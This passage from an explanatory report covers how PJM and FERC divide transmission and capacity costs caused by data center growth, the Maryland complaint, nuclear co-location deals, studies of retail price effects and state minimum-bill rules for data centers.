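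PJM estimates each zone's use of a new line with a computer model of power flows on the grid. The model calculates a distribution factor for each zone, which is the share of each extra megawatt delivered to the zone that would cross the line. If the factor is 8 percent and the zone's peak demand is 6,000 MW, its use is 480 MW.

The next table applies these rules to a hypothetical transmission line that costs $100 million a year. PJM plans the line because data centers are growing in one zone, but the neighboring zone has the same distribution factor.

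| | Peak demand | Use of the line | Share of the half divided by peak | Share of the half divided by use | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone with the data centers | 24,000 MW | 1,920 MW | $7.5 million | $30.0 million | $37.5 million |
| Neighboring zone | 6,000 MW | 480 MW | $1.9 million | $7.5 million | $9.4 million |
| All other zones | 130,000 MW | 800 MW | $40.6 million | $12.5 million | $53.1 million |

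A household pays about $3.90 a year for this line whether it is in the zone with the data centers or the neighboring zone. PJM planned the line because of the new data centers, but if they account for 3,000 MW of their zone's peak, they pay $4.7 million, less than 5 percent of its cost.

Small details of the formula can shift large costs. Until recently, PJM charged a zone nothing for using a line if the zone's distribution factor was below 1 percent. A zone of 24,000 MW with a factor of 0.9 percent would have used 216 MW of a line for free, while a zone of 1,000 MW with a factor of 5 percent would have paid for its 50 MW. In March 2026, FERC ruled against this exemption in a case that a federal court had sent back to it in 2022, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). PJM's *FERC Order on Solution-Based DFAX* (2026) estimates that PJM will have to recalculate the charges for about 1,255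 projects, going back to June 2015, and could have to reallocate more than $1 billion.

### Maryland's complaint

Maryland borders northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers. On 7 May 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) asked FERC to find that PJM's rules charge Maryland customers a share of transmission line costs that is out of proportion to the benefits they receive.

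The Maryland Office of People's Counsel looked at $22 billion of projects that PJM had approved through its competitive planning rounds over three years. PJM's formula assigns $2 billion of this construction to Maryland. The office estimates that customers there will pay $1.6 billion toward that $2 billion over the first ten years, including returns to investors. That is about $26 a year for each resident, although businesses will pay part of it.

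According to the complaint, the lines result overwhelmingly from data center growth outside Maryland. The office had already objected to about $6 billion of lines for the same reason in 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Consumer Watchdog Accuses Regional Grid Operator of Overcharging Marylanders for Power*. Maryland lawmakers support the new complaint and expect PJM to bill the state for billions of dollars more as data centers grow, Utility Dive reported.

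Buckeye Power, which supplies electric cooperatives in Ohio, told FERC that about 10,000 MW of growth in the Virginia zone of the utility Dominion, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. At 12 percent a year, that is $144,000 annually for each new megawatt, nearly three times the $50,000 charge in the example above. If Buckeye is right, ordinary transmission charges would have to be much higher than in the example for the data centers to cover these lines. But Buckeye attributes the whole $12 billion to that growth, and the lines may serve other needs too.

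PJM disputes that point in its *Motion to Dismiss, Conditional Motion to Intervene, and Answer* (2026), arguing that the new lines also make up for closing power plants and respond to other market changes. It says data centers are also growing in a zone that includes part of Maryland. The state imports about 40 percent of its energy, and with about 2,000 MW of plants expected to close, Maryland and Washington, DC, could overtake Virginia as PJM's largest importers at peak demand. PJM also updates each zone's share of the cost every year, so a zone pays more as its data centers use more power.

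When the utilities that own the lines proposed the half-and-half split more than a decade ago, they argued that large lines improve reliability, reduce congestion and power losses, and give everyone better access to power plants. They said a formula based only on use would leave out these benefits. FERC agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the split in 2022.

PJM used to charge the zones whose demand caused an overload. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and customers already use 990 MW. If a new factory adds 20 MW, its zone could owe the full cost of the upgrade, while the zones using the first 990 MW could pay nothing. FERC abandoned this method for that reason and because it ignored how the use of a line changes over 40 years or more. PJM warns that Maryland's complaint could bring the method back, and says the method might not make data centers pay as Maryland hopes.

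PJM makes a good case that Maryland uses the lines, but this doesn't show that Maryland would have needed $2 billion of new lines without the data centers. The yearly updates can raise the charge for the zone where data centers are growing, but households in that zone still share the increase.

PJM and FERC both say that states can decide how to divide transmission costs among their retail customers. Virginia could therefore assign more of its share to data centers. Maryland could do the same with data centers in Maryland, but it can't charge those in Virginia.

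PJM also says it is the wrong target for the complaint, because only the transmission owners have the right to propose a new way of dividing these costs. FERC can order a change if it finds the current method unfair. PJM urged FERC to rule soon because the dispute could make it harder to find sites for lines the grid needs.

### The data center beside the Susquehanna reactors

Amazon once planned to avoid the grid by wiring a data center directly to a nuclear plant. In March 2024, it paid $650 million for a data center site next to Susquehanna, a roughly 2,500 MW plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's main owner, Talen Energy, agreed to supply up to 960 MW to the site.

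PJM's agreement with the plant already allowed 300 MW of direct supply, and PJM asked FERC to raise this to 480 MW. American Electric Power and Exelon, which own utilities across PJM, objected. They estimated that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers.

The utilities' argument depends on where the meter is, because a data center that takes power from a plant before the power reaches the grid doesn't count toward the zone's peak demand and so would pay no transmission charge. At $50,000 per megawatt, a 480 MW data center with an ordinary connection would pay $24 million a year. The utilities said Amazon's data center would still benefit from the grid, which keeps the plant and everything connected to it running steadily. Talen rejected the utilities' estimate and said the data center would not take power from the grid.

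Other customers were already paying for the whole network, so their bills would not rise just because a data center like this didn't pay transmission charges. They would, however, miss out on what it would have contributed with an ordinary connection. They could also face new costs if the reactor's output no longer reached the grid and utilities had to strengthen lines to bring in replacement power. PJM would have less capacity, and its shortage would grow by about as much as if the data center had connected to the grid and the reactor had kept supplying everyone.

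FERC voted two to one to reject PJM's request in November 2024 and upheld its decision in April 2025. The majority found that PJM had not justified departing from its standard agreement. FERC did not decide whether the $140 million estimate was right.

In June 2025, Talen and Amazon announced a larger contract for up to 1,920 MW through 2042. Under the new plan, the local utility, PPL, would deliver the power to Amazon over the grid. Talen expected to move the site next to the plant to this arrangement in spring 2026. The site would then count toward the zone's peak demand and help pay for the network.

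### FERC's rules for data centers at power plants

FERC still had to decide what rules would apply to other companies that wanted direct supply. Constellation had complained in 2024 that PJM had no clear rules for such arrangements. On 18 December 2025, FERC agreed that the rules were unclear and ordered PJM to write new ones, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

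Under FERC's order, the supplier of a data center at a power plant has to buy one of these transmission services for it:

- ordinary service for the data center's full demand, with a temporary service that PJM can interrupt while the utility builds any upgrades
- firm service up to a fixed amount, for a data center that can limit how much it takes from the grid
- service that PJM can interrupt, also up to a fixed amount

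A 480 MW data center might get most of its power directly from a reactor and reserve 100 MW from the grid as backup. If it were charged $50,000 a year for each megawatt reserved, it would pay $5 million a year. That is more than it would have paid under the original Susquehanna plan, but much less than the $24 million for an ordinary connection. The difference is fair if the data center never takes more than 100 MW from the grid. To stay within that limit when the reactor stops, it has to cut its use immediately or run its own generators.

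FERC also told PJM to rewrite an older rule that lets customers subtract the output of generators on their own sites before PJM calculates their charges. The rule can lower a customer's share of transmission costs even when the customer relies on the grid for backup. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that FERC issued a further order on these subjects on 18 June 2026. FERC accepted some of PJM's new rules, rejected others and set some of the terms itself.

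### What grid delivery changes at Calvert Cliffs

Amazon's contract for Calvert Cliffs delivers power over the grid from the start. If its data centers used the full 690 MW at peak demand, their suppliers would pay $34.5 million a year in transmission charges, at $50,000 per megawatt. PJM could still call on the reactors' output in an emergency.

Amazon helps pay for the network in the zone where it uses the power, which may not be the zone where the plant is. If its data centers are in Virginia, the contract might not contribute directly to Maryland's network, even though Calvert Cliffs is in Maryland. Maryland households could still have to pay part of the cost of regional lines for Virginia.

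Delivering power over the grid also doesn't prevent the problem of the $400 million line. A data center far from the plant may need new lines that cost more than it pays, whatever kind of plant its contract supports. For ratepayers, the best location is where the existing grid has spare capacity.

### FERC's inquiry into large loads

In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large loads. The department suggested that large loads pay 100 percent of network upgrade costs, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. That would treat data centers much like power plants.

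On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their rules or propose better ones, according to Sidley's *FERC Launches Region-Specific Reform Initiative for Large-Load Interconnection and Co-Location*. In its order to PJM, FERC preliminarily found that customers lacked enough protection from the cost of upgrades for data centers that arrive late, use less power than expected or never open.

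FERC wants the load-serving entity for a large load to sign a cost recovery agreement with a minimum payment, backed by financial security. It suggested basing the minimum on the megawatts requested. In the earlier example, if the data center asked for 500 MW and never opened, its load-serving entity would still owe about $26 million a year. This would reduce the extra annual cost to other customers from $48 million to about $22 million.

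FERC also said in its order that the customer should be responsible for the cost of the upgrades, which could mean a higher minimum. The Maryland office asked FERC to clarify this and to make utilities promptly credit the payments to customers who had paid the costs. It is also unclear who would sign the agreement. If a utility signs it and the data center disappears, the utility could try to recover the payment from its remaining customers. FERC asked whether the data center could sign an agreement directly instead.

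FERC Commissioner Judy Chang warned that agreements negotiated case by case may not protect customers well enough, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). A standard agreement would help, because a utility eager to attract a data center could otherwise offer it easy terms.

FERC also wants PJM to publish a searchable list of the local upgrades that large loads require, with their costs. PJM already publishes each project's cost and whether growing demand is the main reason for it, but not which projects serve data centers. State commissions need that information to charge data centers for the right projects.

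The order leaves PJM's regional formula unchanged. Ratepayer advocates from five states objected that FERC had failed to address how PJM divides the cost of upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). David Lapp, who heads the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, says in the office's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order* that FERC assumes states have powers they may not have. The Kansas state commission said its minimum payments for large customers protect other customers in Kansas, but can't keep out the costs of regional lines built for data centers that never open.

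### The grid operators' answers in November

FERC originally set a deadline of 17 August for answers but let the grid operators ask for a pause of up to 90 days, according to McGuireWoods. *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026) reports that all six filed their proposals between 13 and 19 November.

PJM proposed studying new data centers and new power plants together in a one-year review. According to Howland, other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains that PJM currently has no queue for data centers.

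A joint study could reduce the total cost of upgrades. If a 500 MW plant and a 500 MW data center are to connect near each other, the grid may need much less work than if PJM and the utility planned for them separately. But it could also be harder to decide which one caused any remaining work. That matters under the present rules because the plant's owner would pay for its own upgrades, while the cost of the data center's upgrades could go into the charge for the whole zone.

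Large electricity buyers oppose PJM's plan. John Miller, who directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, says it would slow both new plants and new customers (Miller 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). A delay would both help and hurt other ratepayers, because slower data center growth would ease the capacity shortage while slower power plant construction would worsen it.

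FERC had not ruled on the proposals by early December. Even if it accepts PJM's, Maryland customers will still pay for lines to Virginia unless FERC also changes the regional formula.

### Whether the uprates need grid work

A reactor that produces more power may need stronger lines or transformers to deliver it. Whether it does depends on the site, and PJM has to study any request to send more power to the grid than a plant's existing rights allow. Calvert Cliffs already has lines for 1,790 MW, and the uprate would add about 11 percent. Google's 890 MW averages about 81 MW for each of the 11 reactors. Increases of this size are usually much easier to connect than a new plant, but a line that is already full could still need an upgrade.

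The published terms of the two deals don't mention grid work or its cost. PJM's rules require Constellation to pay for any network upgrades an uprate needs, but Constellation could recover the money through the contract price. At $100 per kilowatt of added capacity, for example, the work at Calvert Cliffs would cost $19 million. This would add about $1.30 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, on the assumptions used earlier for the Google uprates.

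As an exception to PJM's rule, a plant's owner doesn't have to pay for an upgrade that PJM would have needed anyway for its regional plan. If PJM had already planned to strengthen a line near one of the reactors, ratepayers would pay for that work through their transmission charges, and the extra power from the uprate could use the line too.

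## Effects on energy prices and on household bills

Energy made up 65 percent of PJM's wholesale cost of power in the first seven months of 2026, far more than capacity or transmission. Data centers can raise this cost too, but so can expensive fuel and overloaded lines, which makes the data centers' share of any increase harder to measure.

### How a data center or an uprate changes the hourly price

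PJM runs the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for everyone at that location. Suppose a small grid has the following plants:

- a 1,000 MW reactor that offers its power at $10 per megawatt-hour
- 1,500 MW of efficient gas plants at $30
- 500 MW of coal plants at $45
- 500 MW of old gas turbines at $80

One evening, homes and businesses use 2,600 MW. The table shows the effect of opening a 500 MW data center, uprating the reactor by 150 MW, or doing both.

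| | Total demand | Most expensive plant needed | Price per MWh | Homes and businesses pay for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,600 MW | Coal | $45 | $117,000 |
| Uprate only | 2,600 MW | Efficient gas | $30 | $78,000 |
| Data center only | 3,100 MW | Old gas turbine | $80 | $208,000 |
| Both | 3,100 MW | Coal | $45 | $117,000 |

The uprate lowers the price because PJM no longer needs the most expensive plant. In this hour, 150 MW of new nuclear output cancels the price effect of a 500 MW data center. If the data center used 600 MW, PJM would still need the old turbines and the price would stay at $80. If homes and businesses used only 1,500 MW, as they might at night, the efficient gas plants would set the price in all four cases. A real grid has hundreds of plants with different costs, so the price usually moves in smaller steps.

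If the data center is added without an uprate, total payments for the hour rise by $131,000, of which the data center pays $40,000. Generating the data center's power costs $26,000 if plants offer their power at cost. The other $105,000 of the increase is extra profit for plants that cost less than $80 per megawatt-hour to run, including $35,000 for the reactor's owner.

In *Processing Power*, published through the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, economists Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate that by 2025 data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9 percent nationally and 15.0 percent in northern Virginia. In their preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3 percent by 2028. Their model simulates which plants run each hour in 23 regions that trade power over lines of limited capacity. Roughly half of the increase in payments to generators is a transfer to plants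 that were cheaper to run than the one setting the price.

The estimates are still changing. An earlier version of *Processing Power* put the national effect of existing data centers at 3 to 5 percent.

Energy in PJM cost an average of $50.73 per megawatt-hour in 2025. If data centers had raised that price by 6.9 percent, they would account for about $3.30 of it, or $2.60 a month for a household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours. If they had raised it by 15 percent, the household would pay about $5.30 more a month than it would have without them.

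*Don't Blame the Data Centers* describes a different method, which compares prices in grid zones outside California before and after data centers arrived, adjusting for gas prices. On average, each arrival raised the local wholesale price by $3.44 per megawatt-hour. This figure can't simply be multiplied by the number of arrivals, because ten would then add an implausible $34, about two-thirds of the average price in PJM.

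### Why PJM's wholesale costs rose

PJM's market monitor divides the total that suppliers pay for wholesale power by the electricity their customers use. The table shows how much each part of this cost rose. The 2025 figures come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from its *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

| Increase per MWh | 2024 to 2025 | January–July 2025 to January–July 2026 |
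|---|---|---|
| Energy | $16.69 | $23.96 |
| Capacity | $9.48 | $11.23 |
| Transmission | $0.80 | $1.14 |
| Other | $0.18 | $0.63 |
| Total increase | $27.15 | $36.96 |
| New total cost | $82.67 | $116.53 |

Energy accounts for a little over 60 percent of each increase, capacity for about a third and transmission for 3 percent. The two columns overlap, so they can't be added together. If suppliers passed on the whole $36.96, a household using 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $30 more.

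The monitor attributes $10.48 of the $116.53 to data centers. Utility Dive points out that this figure covers only their effect on capacity, not any effect on energy or transmission.

The monitor also breaks down the energy price by cause. This table uses the real-time market price, which differs slightly from the energy cost in the table above.

| Part of the energy price | Increase, 2024 to 2025 | Increase, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
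|---|---|---|
| Fuel and other consumables | $9.94 (58.5 percent) | $7.26 (34.9 percent) |
| Penalties for overloaded lines | $2.64 (15.5 percent) | $9.43 (45.3 percent) |
| Sellers' market power | $1.20 (7.1 percent) | $1.82 (8.8 percent) |
| Emissions costs | $0.25 (1.5 percent) | $1.06 (5.1 percent) |
| Everything else | $2.96 (17.4 percent) | $1.22 (5.9 percent) |
| Total | $16.99 | $20.79 |

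Fuel was the main cause in 2025, but some of the 58.5 percent could come from higher demand, including demand from data centers, rather than higher fuel prices. An old gas turbine burns more gas per megawatt-hour than an efficient plant, so if extra demand forces PJM to use the turbine, the fuel part of the price rises even when gas costs the same.

The penalties apply when a line carries too much power and PJM has no plant it can use to relieve the line. PJM's software then puts a preset price on the overload, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour in the real-time market, which raises energy prices in the area. PJM often lowers a line's limit in the software, typically by 5 percent, which triggers the penalty sooner. Monitoring Analytics thinks PJM is wrong to apply the penalty in about 94 percent of these cases. The penalties added $3.9 billion more to energy costs in the first half of 2026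 than a year earlier.

Most of the overloads on the largest lines came during Winter Storm Fern in January. Lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" also exceeded their limits for several hours on 26 May. Data centers probably contributed to some of the penalties for these overloads, but the monitor has not estimated how much.

January alone accounts for about a third of the energy cost in the first seven months of 2026. Energy averaged $155 per megawatt-hour that month and about $60 in the other six. But summer prices also rose, with July's energy cost increasing from $62.41 in 2025 to $86.90 in 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics' July *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

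Utility Dive reports that average demand also rose in the first seven months of 2026, by 1.7 percent in peak hours and 2.6 percent in off-peak hours. Data centers run day and night, so they would produce this kind of pattern, but weather can too.

In *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, judged the energy market's results competitive for the first nine months of the year. It doesn't blame the overall increase on a failure of competition.

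### How a new customer can lower rates

A utility has to pay for its poles, lines and any power plants it owns even if its customers use less electricity. A new customer can help pay these fixed costs, which lowers the average rate:

average rate = (fixed cost + variable cost) ÷ units sold

Suppose that each year a utility has fixed costs of $600 million and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, which it buys for $40 each. Its total cost is $1 billion, so the average rate is $100 per megawatt-hour, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then connects to the grid and uses 2 million megawatt-hours a year.

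| | Before | Data center arrives when there is spare capacity | Data center arrives during a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $600 million | $640 million | $700 million |
| Energy price per MWh | $40 | $40 | $50 |
| Electricity sold | 10 million MWh | 12 million MWh | 12 million MWh |
| Total cost | $1,000 million | $1,120 million | $1,300 million |
| Average rate per MWh | $100 | $93 | $108 |
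| Monthly bill for 800 kWh | $80 | $75 | $87 |

The utility's average cost per megawatt-hour falls if serving the data center adds less per megawatt-hour than the old average of $100. With spare capacity, the data center adds $120 million for 2 million megawatt-hours, or $60 per megawatt-hour, so the average falls. In the shortage, it adds $150 per megawatt-hour, so the average rises. Most of the difference comes from the higher energy price, because the utility also pays it on the 10 million megawatt-hours it was already buying.

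Even when the average falls, households may not benefit. If the data center in the middle column negotiated a rate of $55 per megawatt-hour, it would pay $110 million toward the $120 million it added to the utility's costs. Other customers would cover the remaining $10 million, and their rate would rise from $100 to $101. Households gain only if the data center pays more than it adds in costs and the state commission passes on the benefit.

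Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) give a similar condition in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* They expect average prices to fall if one more unit of electricity, including the capacity needed to produce it, costs less than the present average. They think this condition has held almost everywhere in the United States. But it assumes that companies can build new capacity freely, and they warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal permits could reverse the effect.

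PJM is already short of capacity, and high prices have so far brought in few new plants. In states where generators compete, a utility's fixed costs are mostly for wires, so a data center can help pay for those but not directly for power plants. Its effect on market prices reaches everyone who buys power in that market. In the earlier transmission example, a data center that needed only a cheap new line saved a household $1.70 a year, while data centers' effect on capacity prices costs a typical household exposed to those prices roughly $10 a month, or $120 a year.

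### What studies of retail prices have found

Several researchers have tested whether growing demand raises or lowers the rates that customers actually pay.

In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory studied average prices state by state. According to the American Public Power Association, prices fell after inflation in the states where electricity use grew fastest from 2019 to 2024, and generally rose in states where use shrank. This relationship held up well when the researchers accounted for other causes.

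That result covers all growth in electricity use, and it doesn't prove that growth lowered prices, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. In California, the cost of preventing wildfires and paying for their damage raised rates while demand was weak. The consulting firm E3 notes in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that the PJM region was an important exception to the laboratory's results.

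Watten and colleagues used the 1947 plan for the US interstate highways to try to separate cause from correlation. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often run along highways, so states with more planned highway have tended to attract more data centers. Today's electricity prices could not have influenced the 1947 plan. The researchers used the planned length of highway in each of 48 states to predict data center growth, then compared the predictions with residential electricity prices from 2015 to 2024, accounting for population and economic output.

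One study estimates that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity rates by 3.5 percent, with a range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. For 2019 to 2024, the estimated effect was about half as large. The effect was close to zero when the study compared each state with itself over time, without using highway data.

The highway method has weaknesses. The 1947 plan never changes, so the researchers can't use it to compare a state with itself over time and must compare states in the same region instead. Highways could also be related to electricity costs in ways that population and economic output don't capture. The price data also leave out households that buy energy from a competing supplier and delivery from the utility. These households, found in several PJM states, are among the most exposed to market prices.

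In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They linked the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024 to individual utilities' prices, investments and regulatory decisions. Average rates rose by 2.7 percent and residential rates by 2.1 percent. The average increase was 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, and the effects were larger in states where generators compete. Utilities invested more after data centers arrived, and regulators let them recover the cost of more equipment. Prices rose less where the utility made better use of its existing system, as the fixed-cost argument predicts.

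Researchers at Rutgers University's Bloustein School found an increase of about $1.84 a month in household bills after accounting for local incomes. The result was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. They saw some increases four to five years after a data center opened, but had fewer places to compare for those years.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 data center projects they had announced, which would use 38.9 GW by 2030. Household costs from May to October would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wholesale prices would account for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for 32 percent. If developers could build gas plants next to the data centers, the increase would be 0.92 cents.

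The next table applies these estimates to a household that pays $150 a month for 800 kilowatt-hours.

| Study | What changes | Effect on the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, 2015–2024 | Data center capacity in a state doubles | $5.25 lower |
| Watten and colleagues, 2019–2024 | Data center capacity in a state doubles | $2.55 lower |
| Meeks and colleagues, 2010–2024 | Data centers arrive | $3.15 higher |
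| Bloustein School | A data center opens nearby | $1.84 higher, not statistically significant |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2030 | Texas adds 38.9 GW of data centers | $13 higher from May to October |

The Texas figure is the least certain as a forecast, because developers are unlikely to build every project they announce. It also ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the researchers used.

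### Why the results differ

The data in the statistical studies by Wiser, Watten, Meeks and their colleagues all stop at 2024, so they don't cover the effect on bills of the more than ninefold rise in PJM's capacity price in June 2025. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review published by Columbia University, finds that average US prices largely kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then rose faster in 2025. It attributes the change to a range of regional causes rather than growing demand alone.

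For most of those earlier years, many utilities also had spare capacity, so a data center that arrived then was more like the one in the middle column of the fixed-cost table. The same data center in PJM today would be closer to the one in the last column.

Market design also affects household bills. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, but Watten and colleagues found that its residential rates had risen by about the average amount. Its largest utility owns power plants, which gives customers some protection from market prices. Maryland households have much less protection, though the state has far fewer data centers.

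Comparing states can hide the effect of data centers on prices. Suppose data centers in Virginia raise wholesale prices by $5 per megawatt-hour in both Virginia and Maryland. Researchers who treat Maryland as unaffected will find no difference and wrongly conclude that the data centers had no effect. This seems to happen in practice, since trade spreads price increases to regions with few data centers in Kay and colleagues' model. Watten and colleagues checked for effects from neighboring states and found a small increase that was not statistically significant, but their method worked poorly for this test.

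Studies of individual utilities can detect local costs that don't show up in a state average. A new substation, for example, might raise rates only for one utility's customers. This may help explain why Meeks and colleagues found increases where the state-level studies found decreases.

The older studies are good evidence that data centers don't always raise rates. They are much less informative about PJM since 2025, where the auction results and the monitor's figures are better evidence.

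### When wholesale prices reach household bills

Many suppliers buy power for households through multiyear contracts. Suppose a supplier replaces a third of its contracts each year, and the wholesale price rises from $60 to $90 per megawatt-hour.

| Average cost to the supplier per MWh | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays at $90 | $70 | $80 | $90 | $90 |
| Price returns to $60 after one year | $70 | $70 | $70 | $60 |

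If the price stays high, the household doesn't pay the full increase until the third year. If it falls after one year, the household keeps paying for the expensive contracts for two more years. During a short spike, like the one in January 2026, a supplier that has promised a fixed price may have to absorb the loss, but it can ask for more in its next contract.

Other parts of the bill have their own delays. The capacity price from the July 2026 auction takes effect in June 2028. Utilities update transmission charges every year, but a large new line can take many years to build. Distribution costs usually reach bills only after a rate case.

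Savings can take time too. Watten and colleagues found no immediate fall in rates when data center capacity grew, which suggests that any benefit from sharing fixed costs builds up slowly. Utilities may also have to pay for new equipment before a data center starts buying much power.

A Virginia legislative commission projected in 2024 that data centers could put upward pressure on residential bills. The New Jersey State Policy Lab at Rutgers (2026) calls this a serious warning, but says it is not evidence that every nearby household has already seen a large increase.

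Today's bills also don't yet reflect any savings from the Google and Amazon uprates, because the first isn't due until 2028. If all 1,080 MW were running now at 92 percent of capacity, they would supply about 990 MW on average, or 1.1 percent of PJM's average demand in 2025. Average demand grew by about 3,300 MW that year, partly because of the weather. The uprates should lower energy prices in the hours when they replace an expensive plant, but if demand keeps growing this quickly, prices may still rise for other customers, but more slowly.

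## State rate classes and minimum bills for data centers

Federal rules largely determine what a utility's customers as a group owe for transmission and capacity. State commissions decide how to split those costs among customers, along with the cost of local wires and, in some states, power plants. Since 2025, several states have started making data centers pay for the service they reserve, even if they don't use all of it.

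### How a commission divides a utility's costs

In a rate case, the commission first decides how much the utility may collect. In November 2025, Virginia's commission let Dominion raise its base rates by $565.7 million for 2026, less than the $822 million it had requested. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) estimates that this adds $11.24 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

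The commission then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users. It sorts costs by what causes them. Metering and billing costs rise with the number of customers, and fuel costs rise with the amount of electricity they use. The cost of most wires and power plants depends on peak demand.

There are several ways to measure a class's share of demand. Suppose a utility's power plants cost $1 billion a year and serve two classes. Ordinary customers use 6,000 MW at the annual peak, an average of 4,500 MW at the 12 monthly peaks, and an average of 3,000 MW over the year. Data centers use 4,000 MW at every peak and an average of 3,600 MW over the year.

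| Method of dividing the $1 billion | Ordinary customers pay | Data centers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Highest peak of the year | $600 million | $400 million |
| Average of the 12 monthly peaks | $529 million | $471 million |
| Total electricity used | $455 million | $545 million |

A commission could defend any of these methods. Data centers pay more when ordinary hours count for more, because they run day and night.

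Dominion's current method combines a class's average use with its extra demand at peak times. The commission told the company to start moving away from this method because data centers now cause most of the growth in demand. Dominion must present three alternatives in its next rate case, in 2027, including one that uses peak demand from at least six months.

### Why a separate class matters

Customers in the same class pay the same rates, so some can subsidize others without anyone noticing. Dominion's largest customers have shared a class, GS-4. The commission is moving those with very large, steady demand, typical of data centers, into a new class, GS-5.

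Dominion's cost study compared the company's return from each customer group, calculated as the group's payments minus expenses, as a percentage of the investment that served the group. Future GS-5 customers provided a return of 6.28 percent overall and 3.01 percent on transmission. Only outdoor lighting provided a lower return. Customers who will stay in GS-4 provided 20.75 percent overall and 22.41 percent on transmission.

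If the GS-5 group used 90 percent of the equipment, for example, the two groups' combined return would be about 7.7 percent. A commission that saw only this figure wouldn't know that one group was paying so much more than the other.

Creating a rate class for data centers doesn't shift any costs until the state commission changes the rates. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticized the commission for postponing its decision on power plant costs until 2027.

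The commission acted sooner on transmission costs. On 31 July 2026, it changed how Dominion divides about $1.5 billion of them among customer classes, Utility Dive reported. Dominion had proposed using each class's share of demand at the 12 monthly peaks. The commission approved an amended version, which reduced the increase for a typical household from $2.90 to $0.94 a month.

### What each protective term covers

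A minimum bill covers equipment that the utility has built but the customer isn't fully using. Utilities charge large customers for their highest demand in a month as well as for the electricity they use. With a minimum bill, a customer that reserved 100 MW might pay for 85 MW of demand even if its demand peaked at only 40 MW. It wouldn't pay for fuel for the other 45 MW, because no plant would have burned it.

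That protection lasts only as long as the contract. Customers usually pay for wires and substations over decades. If a utility recovers the cost of a substation in equal annual amounts over 40 years, 70 percent is still unpaid at the end of a 12-year contract. If the data center then leaves and nobody else needs the substation, other customers could have to pay the rest.

An exit fee covers the payments a utility would lose if a customer left early. In Virginia, a customer that leaves early owes the minimum charges for the rest of its contract. In Ohio, a customer can't end its contract until five years after its load ramp, the period in which it builds up to full demand. It must then pay 36 months of minimum charges, as much as it would have owed by staying until the end.

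Collateral is cash or a guarantee that the utility can use if the customer doesn't pay. It protects against the same losses as the minimum bill and exit fee, which are worth little if the customer can't pay them. Virginia requires $1.5 million per megawatt, with a discount of up to 70 percent for customers with good credit. AEP Ohio (2026) requires collateral equal to half the minimum charges due over the contract, but exempts customers with high credit ratings and enough cash. Google and Amazon would probably qualify for the exemption if they signed in their own names, but a smaller developer building a data center for them might not.

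When a data center pays upfront to build specific equipment, such as its own substation, the cost never enters other customers' rates. Virginia's July order requires large customers to pay upfront for the substations and lines that connect them to the grid. Google and Amazon had asked for these payments to be voluntary. The commission left payment for larger upgrades farther from the site to a later case.

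According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a separate agreement requires a customer to reimburse all construction costs if it cancels its project, or delays it by more than 12 months, before service starts.

Limits on transferring reserved capacity discourage developers from claiming space on the grid just to sell it. In Ohio, a customer can ask the utility to give up to 25 percent of its reservation to another data center, but the customer can't profit from the transfer. The new customer must provide its own collateral and pay for any equipment the transfer requires. Virginia lets a customer give up 20 percent of its reservation at no cost and another 30 percent if someone else takes it, with three years' notice for each reduction. Transfers can also help other ratepayers by putting idle equipment to use.

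### The rules in six PJM states

The rules differ in how far they reach and how soon they apply.

| State | Status | Customers covered | Minimum payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia (Dominion) | Ordered 25 November 2025; starts 1 January 2027 | 25 MW or more, with steady demand | 85 percent for wires, 60 percent for generation | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 |
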